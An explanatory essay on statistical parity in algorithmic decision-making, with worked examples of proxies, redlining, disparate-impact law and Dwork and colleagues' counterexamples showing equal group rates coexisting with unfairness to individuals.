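# Statistical parity, its unfairness to individuals, and conditional statistical parity as a partial repair

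## What a fair decision rule is asked to do

Statistical parity is a standard of fairness for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, an interview, a place at university or release before trial. It requires that every group, for example each race or each sex, receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Computer scientists took an interest in it around 2010, as banks, employers and universities began to hand parts of these decisions to statistical models that learn from past records. Critics soon pointed out that a lender can meet the standard exactly and still treat particular people in ways that almost anyone would call unfair.

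Conditional statistical parity, one proposed repair, requires equal rates only among people who share certain attributes that may legitimately affect the decision, such as the number of previous convictions in a bail decision. It is hard to judge how much of the objection this answers without a few definitions, and without seeing why the simplest remedy, hiding race or sex from whoever decides, does so little.

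### Decisions, groups and outcomes

The variable x stands for everything a decision-maker has on record about a person, such as income, debts, age and perhaps race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision rule as a function d that turns x into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the person receives a given decision. A value of 1 means the person certainly receives it, 0 means they never do, and 0.5 means the chance is that of a coin toss. The paper is about bail, where the decision is detention, so a high d(x) is bad for the defendant. In lending, the decision is to grant the loan, so a high d(x) is good for the applicant. The mathematics is the same, but it is easy to confuse the favorable and unfavorable outcomes when moving between the two.

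A person's group is g(x). Groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend. The outcome, y, is what the decision-maker wants to predict. For a loan, y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank needs a rule because it doesn't know y when it decides, and it never learns y for applicants it turns away. The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom y is 1.

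An imaginary bank has 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. It records only whether each applicant's income is high, middle or low. It lends to everyone with a high income, tosses a coin for each applicant with a middle income, and refuses the rest.

| Income | d(x) | Share who would repay | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 90% | 250 | 150 |
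| Middle | 0.5 | 70% | 150 | 150 |
| Low | 0 | 50% | 100 | 200 |

On average, group A receives 325 loans (250 plus half of 150), a rate of 65%, and group B receives 225 (150 plus half of 150), a rate of 45%. The base rates of repayment are closer, since 380 of the 500 applicants in group A would repay (76%) and 340 of the 500 in group B (68%). Applicants with the same income repay equally often in both groups, so the difference in base rates comes entirely from income. The gap of 8 points in repayment becomes a gap of 20 points in loans because the bank refuses every low earner, although half of them would have repaid.

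### Why hiding the protected attribute fails

The bank's rule is already blind, meaning that it does not use group membership. Blindness has a long history in law. Sharma (2026) explains in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that anti-discrimination law in regulated fields such as lending recognises two kinds of harm. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make the decision. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking process leaves groups with different outcomes. Leaving race out of the model is the customary way to avoid disparate treatment.

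It offers no protection against disparate impact, as the 65% and the 45% show. In real bail decisions, some American judges consult COMPAS, a scoring system that uses more than 100 factors but not race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, were still substantially more likely than white defendants to receive a high-risk score.

Worse, blindness does not rule out disparate treatment. Suppose the bank's town has two postcodes, and 450 of the 500 applicants in group A live in the north while 450 of the 500 in group B live in the south. A manager who wants to keep group B out can approve everyone in the north and refuse everyone in the south. Group A then gets loans at a rate of 90% and group B at a rate of 10%, even though the bank's records have no field for group. The postcode is a proxy, meaning an attribute or combination of attributes that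 reveals the protected one. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "redundant encoding". The record in effect holds the same information twice, so removing the group field does not remove the information.

The manager's policy is a crude version of redlining, the practice of denying people credit because of where they live, however well qualified they are. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023), the Federal Housing Administration, which insured American mortgages, began redlining as soon as it opened in 1934. Its staff held that no loan was sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might move in. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that the Housing Administration's exclusions began before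 another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew the maps that many accounts blame for redlining, and changed little afterwards.

Officials who practiced historical redlining looked at who lived in a district and wrote race into their underwriting manual, so the practice was not blind to race. Computer scientists use the term "redlining" more loosely. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses it for indirect discrimination through an attribute such as postal code, which remains possible even when race itself cannot be used. The paper also describes a lawsuit against a large consultancy that rejected job candidates with criminal records. Criminal records correlated with race in the data, and by the paper's account the court found the practice discriminatory even though the firm had not intended to discriminate.

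Dwork and colleagues close their paper with a catalogue of practices that a good definition of fairness should prevent, and several of them still work under blindness. One relies on redundant encoding. Deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study nicknamed "Gaydar" had predicted whether men were interested in men from the sexual preferences of their male friends. Another practice generalises redlining. A firm cuts off business with a segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented, even if the group is not a majority there. If group B makes up 10% of the population and 30% of the segment, its share of the people dropped is three times its share of the population. Seven in ten of the people who lose out belong to other groups, which makes the discrimination much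 harder to recognise than a red line on a map.

None of this requires bad intentions, or even a single attribute that reveals a person's group. A name on a CV can reveal gender by itself, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out, but so can a browsing history whose individual entries each reveal little. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Suppose that n independent features each follow a normal distribution, and that the averages of two equally large groups differ by δ standard deviations on each feature. The best guess at a person's group is then right with probability Φ(δ√n/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 0.2, a difference too small to notice, one feature gives 54%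 accuracy, a hundred give 84%, and four hundred give 98%.

A model trained on such data will use these combinations whenever group membership helps to predict the outcome. Barocas and colleagues argue that a model retrained without the protected attribute will reconstruct it from the remaining features and compute essentially the same function as before. Free text raises the same problem. Sharma cites experiments in which language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone.

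The proxies could be deleted too, but they are hard to find. Analysts usually look for them by measuring each attribute's average association with the protected trait over the whole population. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, shows that such measures miss attributes that reveal the protected trait of only a few people. In a standard census dataset, the country-of-birth entry "United States" has more mutual information (a common measure of how much one variable reveals about another) with being Asian or Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" does. Yet knowing that a person was born in Vietnam would help far more in guessing their race.

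Deleting proxies also removes information that a lender may properly want. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject wholesale removal because a postal code carries information not only about race but also about local property prices, which bear on whether a mortgage is a sound loan. Sharma measured the loss in a model that predicts which Californians earn more than $50,000. In that case, having no high-school diploma is a weak proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which covers about 29% of people without a diploma and 12% of everyone. Removing schooling from the model cut the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random lower earner from 89.6% to 88.7%. The loss is small for one attribute, but the deletions have no obvious stopping point because, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, it is difficult to find legitimate attributes that do not correlate at least partly with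 race.

Even if a decision rule could be made blind to a protected attribute, doing so would sometimes be a mistake. Barocas and colleagues note that the right medication sometimes depends on race, because race correlates with underlying causes, and that making treatment independent of race can harm the patient.

### Equal groups and comparable people

If we cannot tell from a rule's inputs whether it is fair, we have to examine its decisions. One way is to average d(x) over each group and check whether the averages are equal, as statistical parity does. Another way is to compare d(x) for two people who are alike in everything that matters for the decision. This leads to individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar chances of each outcome.

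Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals are separate questions, but redlining obscures the difference because it is unfair to both. It deprives a whole group of credit, and it turns away a solvent applicant on one side of a boundary while an equally solvent applicant on the other side gets a loan. The imaginary bank's income rule gives any two applicants with the same income the same chance of a loan. If income is the right yardstick, the rule is fair to every individual, but the groups still receive loans at rates of 65% and 45%.

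A rule can also satisfy statistical parity while treating similar individuals differently. Suppose the bank lends to half of each group, choosing the 250 applicants with high incomes in group A and 250 applicants at random in group B. High earners in group A are certain to get a loan and low earners are certain not to, while everyone in group B has a 50% chance regardless of income.

The catalogue of Dwork and colleagues includes what they call reverse tokenism, a wrong done almost entirely to an individual. A bank accused of refusing someone a loan because of her race might answer by pointing to an obviously better qualified applicant of another race whom it also refused. To have such an example, the bank deliberately refuses one good customer. This clearly injures that customer, but a comparison of group averages would not detect it, because a single refusal barely changes any group's rate.

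Fairness to individuals is harder to assess than fairness between groups. Anyone with a list of decisions and group labels can compare two groups' rates, but judging whether two people are comparable requires a view about what matters for the decision, and people disagree about that.

Dwork and colleagues circulated their paper in November 2011 and published it in 2012. It contains both the best-known argument that statistical parity is not a sufficient standard and a formal definition of individual fairness. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which shares three authors with that paper, briefly restated the argument and tried to build a system that would serve both statistical parity and individual fairness. Žliobaitė and colleagues had meanwhile argued in 2011 that part of a gap between groups may have an acceptable explanation, and that forcing rates to be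 equal regardless creates discrimination in the other direction. A longer journal version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders), followed in 2013. Most later writers quote the formula for conditional statistical parity from Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), who credited the definition to earlier work and measured how much it would reduce public safety.

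## Statistical parity and the reasons for wanting it

Corbett-Davies and colleagues write statistical parity as one equation:

E[d(X) | g(X)] = E[d(X)]

X is the record of a person drawn at random, and E stands for an average. The left side is the average chance of the decision within a group, and the right side is the average over everyone. The equation holds when every group's rate equals the overall rate. At the imaginary bank, the overall rate is 55%, but the rate is 65% for group A and 45% for group B, so the income rule does not satisfy the equation.

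The equation does not include the outcome y or specify which members of a group get the loans. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) credits parity with being transparent and simple to calculate, and adds that an algorithm can satisfy it without responding to any data; a bank that refuses everyone, for example, has perfect parity.

A less drastic way for the bank to reach parity is to keep making 550 loans, including one to every high earner, but lend to one in six middle earners in group A and five in six in group B. Each group then gets 275 loans. The bank loses no money by the change, because middle earners repay equally often in both groups, but a middle earner's chances of a loan now depend heavily on group.

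Parity can also be defined by the make-up of the people selected. Group A makes up half of the bank's applicants but 59% of its borrowers. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that a group's share of the people selected equals its share of the population if and only if the selection rates are equal. They note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for this comparison when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation.

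### Measuring a departure from parity

Few real rules satisfy the equation exactly. The simplest way to measure how far a rule falls short is to subtract the lower group's rate from the higher group's, which gives 20 percentage points at the bank. Another is to divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 45/65, or about 0.69. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, give the usual thresholds as a difference no greater than some small number ε, or a ratio of at least 0.8.

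The difference and the ratio between two groups' selection rates can diverge sharply when the rates are near 0% or 100%. If a firm hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. If it hires 99% and 98%, the difference is the same but the ratio is 0.99. The ratio also depends on whether one counts hires or rejections. In the second example, the rejection rates are 1% and 2%, so their ratio is 0.5.

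Dwork and colleagues needed a measure for decisions with more than two outcomes, such as which of several credit cards to show a visitor to a website. They used total variation distance. For each outcome, take the gap between the shares of the two groups that receive it, ignoring the sign, then add up the gaps and halve the total:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P and Q are the two groups' distributions over outcomes, and the sum runs over every outcome a. Suppose a website shows a premium card to 50% of group A, a standard card to 30% and a secured card to 20%, while the figures for group B are 30%, 30% and 40%. The gaps are 20, 0 and 20 points, and half their sum gives a distance of 0.2. A rule satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if this distance is at most ε. With only two outcomes, the distance is the difference in rates, so the bank's income rule has parity up to bias 0.2.

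### What an outcome reveals about membership

Dwork and colleagues draw two consequences from this definition in their Proposition 3.1. One is that, for any set of outcomes, the two groups' chances of receiving something in the set differ by at most ε, because total variation distance is the largest such gap over all possible sets. A lender therefore can't hide a large gap by splitting it across many outcomes. If a lender shows each of ten inferior cards to group B two percentage points more often than to group A, the gap counts as 20 points.

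The other half of the proposition runs in the opposite direction, from the outcome back to the group. Dwork and colleagues gloss it as saying that a person's outcome provides no information about which group the person belongs to. Under exact parity this is right, and Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of membership after seeing the outcome = odds before × (rate of that outcome in group A ÷ rate in group B)

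If parity is exact, the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change. Under the income rule, the odds that a borrower belongs to group A rise from 1:1 to 65:45.

The inequality as printed is too strong for approximate parity. According to it, the probabilities of belonging to each group, given an outcome, differ by at most ε. But if one group makes up 10% of the population and the other 90%, these probabilities differ by 80 percentage points even when both groups receive the outcome at the same rate. The inequality can also fail when the groups are equal in size. Of the applicants the imaginary bank refuses, 61% belong to group B and 39% to group A, a gap of 22 points when ε is 20. If 1% of one group receives a rare outcome and nobody in the other does, ε is only 0.01, yet the outcome identifies the group with certainty. Approximate parity therefore keeps common outcomes from revealing much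 about membership when the groups are similar in size, but it doesn't ensure this for rare outcomes.

### The case for equal rates

Parity catches discrimination that blindness misses because it doesn't depend on how a rule reached its decisions. The manager who lent only in the northern postcode would have failed the parity test whichever field served as the proxy. Dwork and colleagues criticize parity but grant that it "neutralizes redundant encodings".

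This argument assumes that an attribute that produces a gap between groups does so as a proxy for group membership, which is often false. Income at the imaginary bank correlates with group, but it also predicts repayment equally well in both groups. Parity cancels the effect of income on the groups' rates just as it cancels the effect of postcode, because comparing rates cannot distinguish a proxy from a relevant attribute that is more common in one group.

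A more practical reason for wanting parity is that it needs no outcome data. An auditor can compute it from a list of decisions and group labels, without knowing who would have repaid a loan. Bargh and colleagues, of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, think this is why parity is so common in practice, and mention a study that used it to examine the over-representation of minorities in Dutch criminal justice.

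Outcome data may also record past discrimination. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the arrest records exaggerate that group's reoffending, and a model trained on them will probably learn to discriminate. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome unreliable.

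The weak step in this argument is inferring that the true base rates are equal because the recorded ones are wrong. Biased policing could produce all of a recorded gap or only part of it. An auditor without outcome data also learns little about errors from selection rates. Bargh and colleagues show that groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, state the missing premise and call it "we're all equal". They separate the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, such as a student's grit or intelligence, from the available measurements, such as test scores. "We're all equal" is the assumption that groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities, whatever the measurements show. The rival assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that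 the measurements are accurate. As a reason to doubt that the measurements are accurate, they cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students.

"On the (im)possibility of fairness" proves that equalising outcomes across groups guarantees non-discrimination if "we're all equal", meaning that the groups do not really differ in the qualities relevant to the decision. Non-discrimination here means that the whole process, from a person's real qualities to the decision, does not distort the distances between groups much more than the distances between individuals within a group. The guarantee holds however biased the measurements are, but it fails if the groups really differ. Equal rates then discriminate against the group that performs better at the task, because its members receive worse decisions than less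 skilled members of the other group.

Nobody can check the premise directly, because the measurements fail to capture the underlying qualities. Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), concludes that much of the conflict between group and individual fairness is a disagreement about which assumption to make. Someone who thinks that a test understates one group's ability can correct for it by equalising the groups' rates, or by treating a score of 600 in that group as similar to a higher score in another.

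Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ now but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as bad schools. They use a single axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the first reading is justified by a claim about people's present abilities and the second by a claim about what society owes them.

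*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes these by adding an earlier stage, a person's potential at birth. "Life's bias" is whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability, and measurement bias is whatever makes equal ability look unequal. In an example borrowed from Binns, women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have given men more leeway over late payments, which is measurement bias. Or women may be more likely to be single parents and find repayment harder, which is life's bias. The individual woman isn't responsible for the disadvantage in either case, so it seems unfair that she should bear it.

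This suggests requiring parity if and only if groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has produced a gap between them. But what counts as unjust is politically disputed. Luck egalitarians hold that any inequality people are not responsible for is unjust, while John Rawls's theory permits some inequalities of natural talent if they benefit the worst off. Some people also see nothing unjust in the advantage children get from parents who read them bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures.

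Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule with one counterexample for each direction. In one, discrimination has kept a group poor and living near chemical factories, where pollution gives more of its babies a severe congenital disorder. A perfectly accurate test identifies the affected fetuses, and a therapy cures them but causes regular migraines. The poorer group receives the therapy more often, which violates parity, and the cause of the difference is plainly unjust. Yet enforcing parity would mean treating someone who is healthy or failing to treat someone who is ill, which no one has any reason to want.

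The example depends on the therapy benefiting only people who are ill. But most job applicants want the job even if they are not the best candidate, so someone always has a reason to prefer a different allocation. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that many decisions are more like the medical case than they seem. For example, a place at a university that is too demanding may harm the student who gets it. This is true of some decisions, but it seems unlikely to apply to most hiring.

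Their other counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. One group lives mainly in the dense city and the other mainly in the suburbs, because of mild preferences rather than injustice. Sending the drones where they will save the most lives might give city dwellers ten times the suburban residents' chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, although they would balance this against the number of lives saved and admit that the example is less robust than the medical one. If they are right, parity can matter even when there is no past injustice to correct.

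### The perfect predictor

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the most general objection to parity. When base rates differ, even a rule that predicts every outcome correctly violates parity. If the bank could foresee exactly who would repay, it would lend to 380 people in group A and 340 in group B, at rates of 76% and 68%. To comply with parity, it would have to refuse 40 people in group A who would repay, lend to 40 in group B who would not, or do some of each. At any common rate, it would make at least 40 mistakes. Hardt and colleagues find it hard to call the perfect predictor discriminatory, since its decisions match what happens.

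The reply is that what "actually happens" may be unjust or badly recorded. A perfect predictor of arrests reproduces whatever bias the police have. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) rightly limits the objection to cases where the link between group and outcome is unobjectionable. The objection is therefore decisive against parity as a universal requirement, but much weaker where the records are suspect. Loan repayment is a better record than arrest, but even an accurate record can reflect an unjust disadvantage, such as the burden on single parents. A lender that ignores the resulting difference in repayment takes on part of the cost of that injustice, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should.

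Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds instead, which compares selection rates only among people with the same actual outcome. Those who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, and so must those who would not. The perfect predictor always passes. Bargh and colleagues examined whether a rule can satisfy both standards at once. Let p be a group's base rate, t the chance of selection for someone who would repay, and f the chance for someone who would not. The group's selection rate is then

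q = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f. A group with base rate p is then selected at rate pt + (1 − p)f, so the two groups' selection rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(t − f), where p₀ and p₁ are their base rates. Parity requires this difference to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or t equals f, in which case the rule predicts the outcome no better than a lottery.

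Their example is a hypothetical bank that screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time (33%), and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did (10%).

| Screening rule | Selected, experienced / young | Selected among those who repaid | Selected among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalized odds | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
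| Parity | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

The parity rule treats good payers alike, but a young worker who will not repay is two and a half times as likely to be approved as an experienced worker who will not repay. Bargh and colleagues acknowledge an earlier version of the mathematical result. They add a graphical treatment and recommend that the Dutch bodies that rely on parity investigate the base rates before interpreting a gap or the absence of one.

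### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law includes a looser standard related to parity. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A worker who claims disparate impact need not prove that the employer meant to discriminate, as National Law Review explains. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's, the employer may have to answer a claim of disparate impact.

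Suppose a firm hires 60 of 120 male applicants (50%) and 28 of 80 female applicants (35%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold. Hiring 32 women (40%) would have met the threshold exactly. An employer that falls short can still argue that the practice is a business necessity.

The leeway lets a perfect predictor pass in some cases but not in others. At the imaginary bank, where the rates are 76% and 68%, a perfect predictor would pass with a ratio of 0.89. For the Dutch mortgages, where the rates are 33% and 10%, it would fail with a ratio of 0.3. Hertweck and colleagues cite research in which vendors of hiring software treated this rule of thumb as a hard constraint.

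An employer that misses the threshold may be tempted to correct its numbers by taking group into account, which is disparate treatment. The imaginary bank did this when it gave middle earners in group B five times the chance of those in group A. The conflict between avoiding disparate impact and avoiding disparate treatment is now central to federal policy. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, directs the EEOC to take all appropriate action to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement, including by dropping lawsuits, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's review *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

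On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC has interpreted and applied them. According to the Justice Department's press release, the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination because unequal results could make them liable regardless of their likely intent. Former EEOC leaders replied, as the law firm Husch Blackwell reports, that the Supreme Court has long allowed both the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions to operate as written, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence that only one justice signed.

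Other agencies have moved the same way. ABC News reported that in July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory for disproportionately harming one group, unless the discrimination is intentional. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, an area where neutral hiring rules often produce racial gaps.

As far as public reports show, the four-fifths rule was still in effect in early December 2026. The federal regulatory agenda projected that the EEOC would take final action in November 2026 to withdraw its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. National Law Review notes that the withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. It would not repeal the statute either, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. According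 to the law firm Hinckley Allen, many states have been writing disparate-impact liability into their own laws.

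## How statistical parity can hold while individuals are treated unfairly

An employer can tell from its selection rates how many people it chose from each group, but not whether it chose the right ones. Dwork and colleagues used this limitation to construct three counterexamples to statistical parity: reduced utility, the self-fulfilling prophecy and subset targeting. In all three, the groups' rates are equal, yet the outcome is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view.

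### The self-fulfilling prophecy

A firm receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In each group 30 applicants are qualified, and the firm can tell from the CVs which ones. It invites 20 people from each group to an interview, so the interview rate is 20% in both and statistical parity holds exactly. But the firm invites only qualified applicants from group A and only unqualified applicants from group B. Since only qualified people do well enough at interview to get a job, everyone the firm hires will come from group A.

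The firm has wronged the 30 qualified applicants in group B. They had no chance of an interview, while equally qualified people in group A had a two-in-three chance. The 20 interviews given to others in their group did not help them. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) argues more generally that token selections do not guarantee fairness, because qualified members of the protected group still lose out.

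In Dwork and colleagues' version, the firm does this to justify discriminating later. Once all 20 candidates from group B have failed, it can argue against "wasting" resources on the group. A model trained on the 40 interview results would learn that group membership predicts success perfectly, although the two groups are equally able. The interview results could not correct this mistake, because the firm never interviewed the qualified people it passed over.

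A firm can do much of this damage without meaning to. The paper's appendix describes a less malicious decision-maker who simply picks members of the protected group at random, and so builds a bad track record for them inadvertently. With the same applicants, the possibilities look like this:

| How the firm fills 20 interviews | Qualified people interviewed | Chance for a qualified applicant | Chance for an unqualified applicant |
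|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, by merit | 20 | 67% | 0% |
| Group B, deliberately badly | 0 | 0% | 29% |
| Group B, at random | 6 on average | 20% | 20% |

Random selection gives group B a success rate of about 30% at interview, against 100% for group A. A manager who didn't know how the firm picked the candidates would conclude that group A's applicants were more than three times as good.

The two groups in the example have the same base rate, with 30 qualified applicants each, whereas the perfect-predictor objection of Hardt and colleagues depends on a difference in base rates. A firm could satisfy parity by inviting the best 20 applicants from each group, all of them qualified. Even someone who accepts the premise that "we're all equal" therefore has to admit that equal rates do not protect the qualified applicants in group B.

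In 2013, Zemel and colleagues restated the objection: an employer can discriminate in employment while keeping parity among the people it interviews, by deliberately inviting unqualified members of the protected group "in the expectation that they will fail". Dwork and colleagues had already made most of this argument in their earlier paper, where they cited a private communication from the law professor Tal Zarsky about interviews at certain firms. Auditors checked that these firms interviewed enough minority candidates, and the firms took less care to invite the strongest ones.

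The restatement adds a separation between the stage where parity holds (the interview) and the stage where the discrimination takes effect (the job offer). This makes the objection easier to understand, but also easier to answer, because an auditor could also compare hiring rates, which are 20% and 0% in the numerical example.

However, checking the final decision would not catch every version. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) describes a hypothetical company that hires 35% of its male applicants after rigorous selection and 35% of its female applicants indiscriminately. The hiring rates are equal, but the women hired will probably perform worse on average, and the company's own appraisals will then seem to show that women are worse at the work.

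### When the same degree means different things

The reduced-utility example involves no malice. Dwork and colleagues suppose that one group's culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the other group's culture does the reverse. An organisation that wants talented people but doesn't know about this difference selects for economics.

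Suppose that 20 of the 30 qualified applicants in group A studied economics and none of the unqualified ones did. In group B, all 30 qualified applicants studied engineering, and 20 of the unqualified ones studied economics. The firm invites every applicant who studied economics. It interviews 20 qualified people from group A and 20 unqualified people from group B, as the malicious firm did. An auditor with a complete list of applicants, qualifications and invitations could not tell the two firms apart by their results.

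As before, the talented engineer from group B misses out on an interview. This time the firm is also worse off, which is why the example has its name. It gave half its interviews to people it did not want, while 30 people it did want were available.

The problem would remain even if an economics degree were unrelated to talent in group B, rather than a sign of low talent. About six of the 20 economists the firm invited would then be qualified, the same as if it had chosen at random.

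Dwork and colleagues point out that the firm's errors come from ignoring group membership. Its rule treats any two economists alike, but a fairer rule would have to weigh an engineering degree differently depending on the holder's group. Zemel and colleagues call this the "inversion" problem. In their version, high grades in economics predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports predicts it in another. Their system can give an attribute a different weight for each group. This may help the engineer, but it makes explicit use of a protected attribute, which raises legal difficulties.

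A complete reversal like this is probably rare. Hardt and colleagues describe a more ordinary way to get the same result, in which a model accepts qualified people in group A but unqualified people in group B because it had little or no training data on group B. A model that learned the signs of talent from group A will apply them to group B. The problem therefore requires both a shortage of data and a real difference in what those signs mean in the two groups.

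### Parity for a group but not for its parts

Subset targeting is possible because a group's overall rate can match everyone else's even when the rates of its subsets differ widely.

Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who shows an ad to members of the protected group who are likely to be interested in the product, and to other people who are very unlikely to be. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the advertiser shows the ad to 200 of each. If half of the interested viewers and 1% of the uninterested ones click, the ad gets 100 clicks from the protected group and two from everyone else. Statistical parity holds, so knowing that someone saw the ad reveals nothing about their group, but someone who clicked has a 98% chance of being in the protected group.

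Who is wronged depends on what is advertised. If the ad is for a good job, the people wronged are those outside the protected group who would be interested but never hear of it. If it is for a ruinous loan, they are the members of the protected group most likely to take it. And if people prefer to keep their membership in the group private, every member who clicks on the ad reveals it.

The paper returns to the problem when discussing whether parity can hide sensitive information from advertisers. In its example, HIV-positive people are the protected group, and an advertiser wants to single them out. Parity stops the advertiser from doing this directly. But suppose the advertiser is really interested in people who have AIDS, the advanced stage of the infection.

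Suppose a population of 100,000 includes 1,000 people who are HIV-positive, 50 of whom have AIDS. An advertiser forms a segment from all 50 people with AIDS and a random 5% of the HIV-negative population, which is 4,950 people. The segment contains 5% of HIV-positive people and 5% of HIV-negative people, so statistical parity holds. The advertiser can then reach everyone with AIDS by showing the segment an ad, or exclude them all by refusing to do business with the segment.

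Dwork and colleagues say that the refusal would sacrifice "just a small amount of business" among HIV-negative people. This is true only when the targeted subset is a small part of the protected group. With these numbers, the advertiser gives up 5% of its HIV-negative customers, but if half of the HIV-positive people had AIDS, it would have to give up half of its HIV-negative customers. Under parity, the advertiser loses more business the larger the share of the protected group it excludes, so parity does little to protect a small subset.

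Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each combination of two races and two sexes, and the firm interviews all the Black women, all the white men and nobody else. Half of each race and half of each sex get interviews, but Black men and white women get none. One obvious response is to protect these subsets too. Kearns and colleagues took up this idea in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), whose title compares the problem to drawing electoral boundaries for partisan advantage.

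Kearns and colleagues propose requiring parity across a very large collection of subgroups, each defined by some function of the protected attributes. An auditor could not check them all one at a time, but they prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to the standard learning problem of predicting the decisions from the protected attributes with better than trivial accuracy. In the example of the 400 applicants, someone who guesses the firm's decisions from race alone or sex alone will be right half the time, but someone who uses both will always be right. The rule they use to guess correctly describes the favoured subgroup.

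This learning problem is hard in the worst case, though standard methods can often handle it in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the resulting algorithm as a game between a Learner, which looks for an accurate and fair rule, and an Auditor, which looks for the subgroup that the rule treats worst. It also reports experiments in which common fairness methods often achieved parity for each protected attribute separately but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) notes that such gaps can arise without malicious intent.

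Checking parity within subgroups would expose the firm that interviews only Black women and white men. It would expose the HIV advertiser only if someone had counted AIDS as a protected attribute. It would do nothing for the qualified applicants in group B, because being qualified isn't a protected attribute and nobody thinks that qualified and unqualified people should get interviews at the same rate. Requiring parity for every possible subset, including single individuals, would give everyone the same chance, as in a lottery. Equal rates don't determine which differences between people may affect the decision, so anyone who wants to extend parity to smaller groups has to decide that separately.

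### Malice, ignorance and indifference

The examples differ in what the decision-maker has done wrong, and this matters for what would put it right.

A malicious firm knows who is qualified and uses that knowledge against group B, so better data would only help it discriminate. The ignorant firm that selects economists would welcome better data, because its mistake makes it lose good candidates. Räz (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. He calls it gerrymandering when someone changes a set of predictions in a way that leaves one measure of fairness untouched but opens a gap in another. It is "malignant" if the person makes the change to open the gap, and "non-malignant" if the gap is an unintended consequence.

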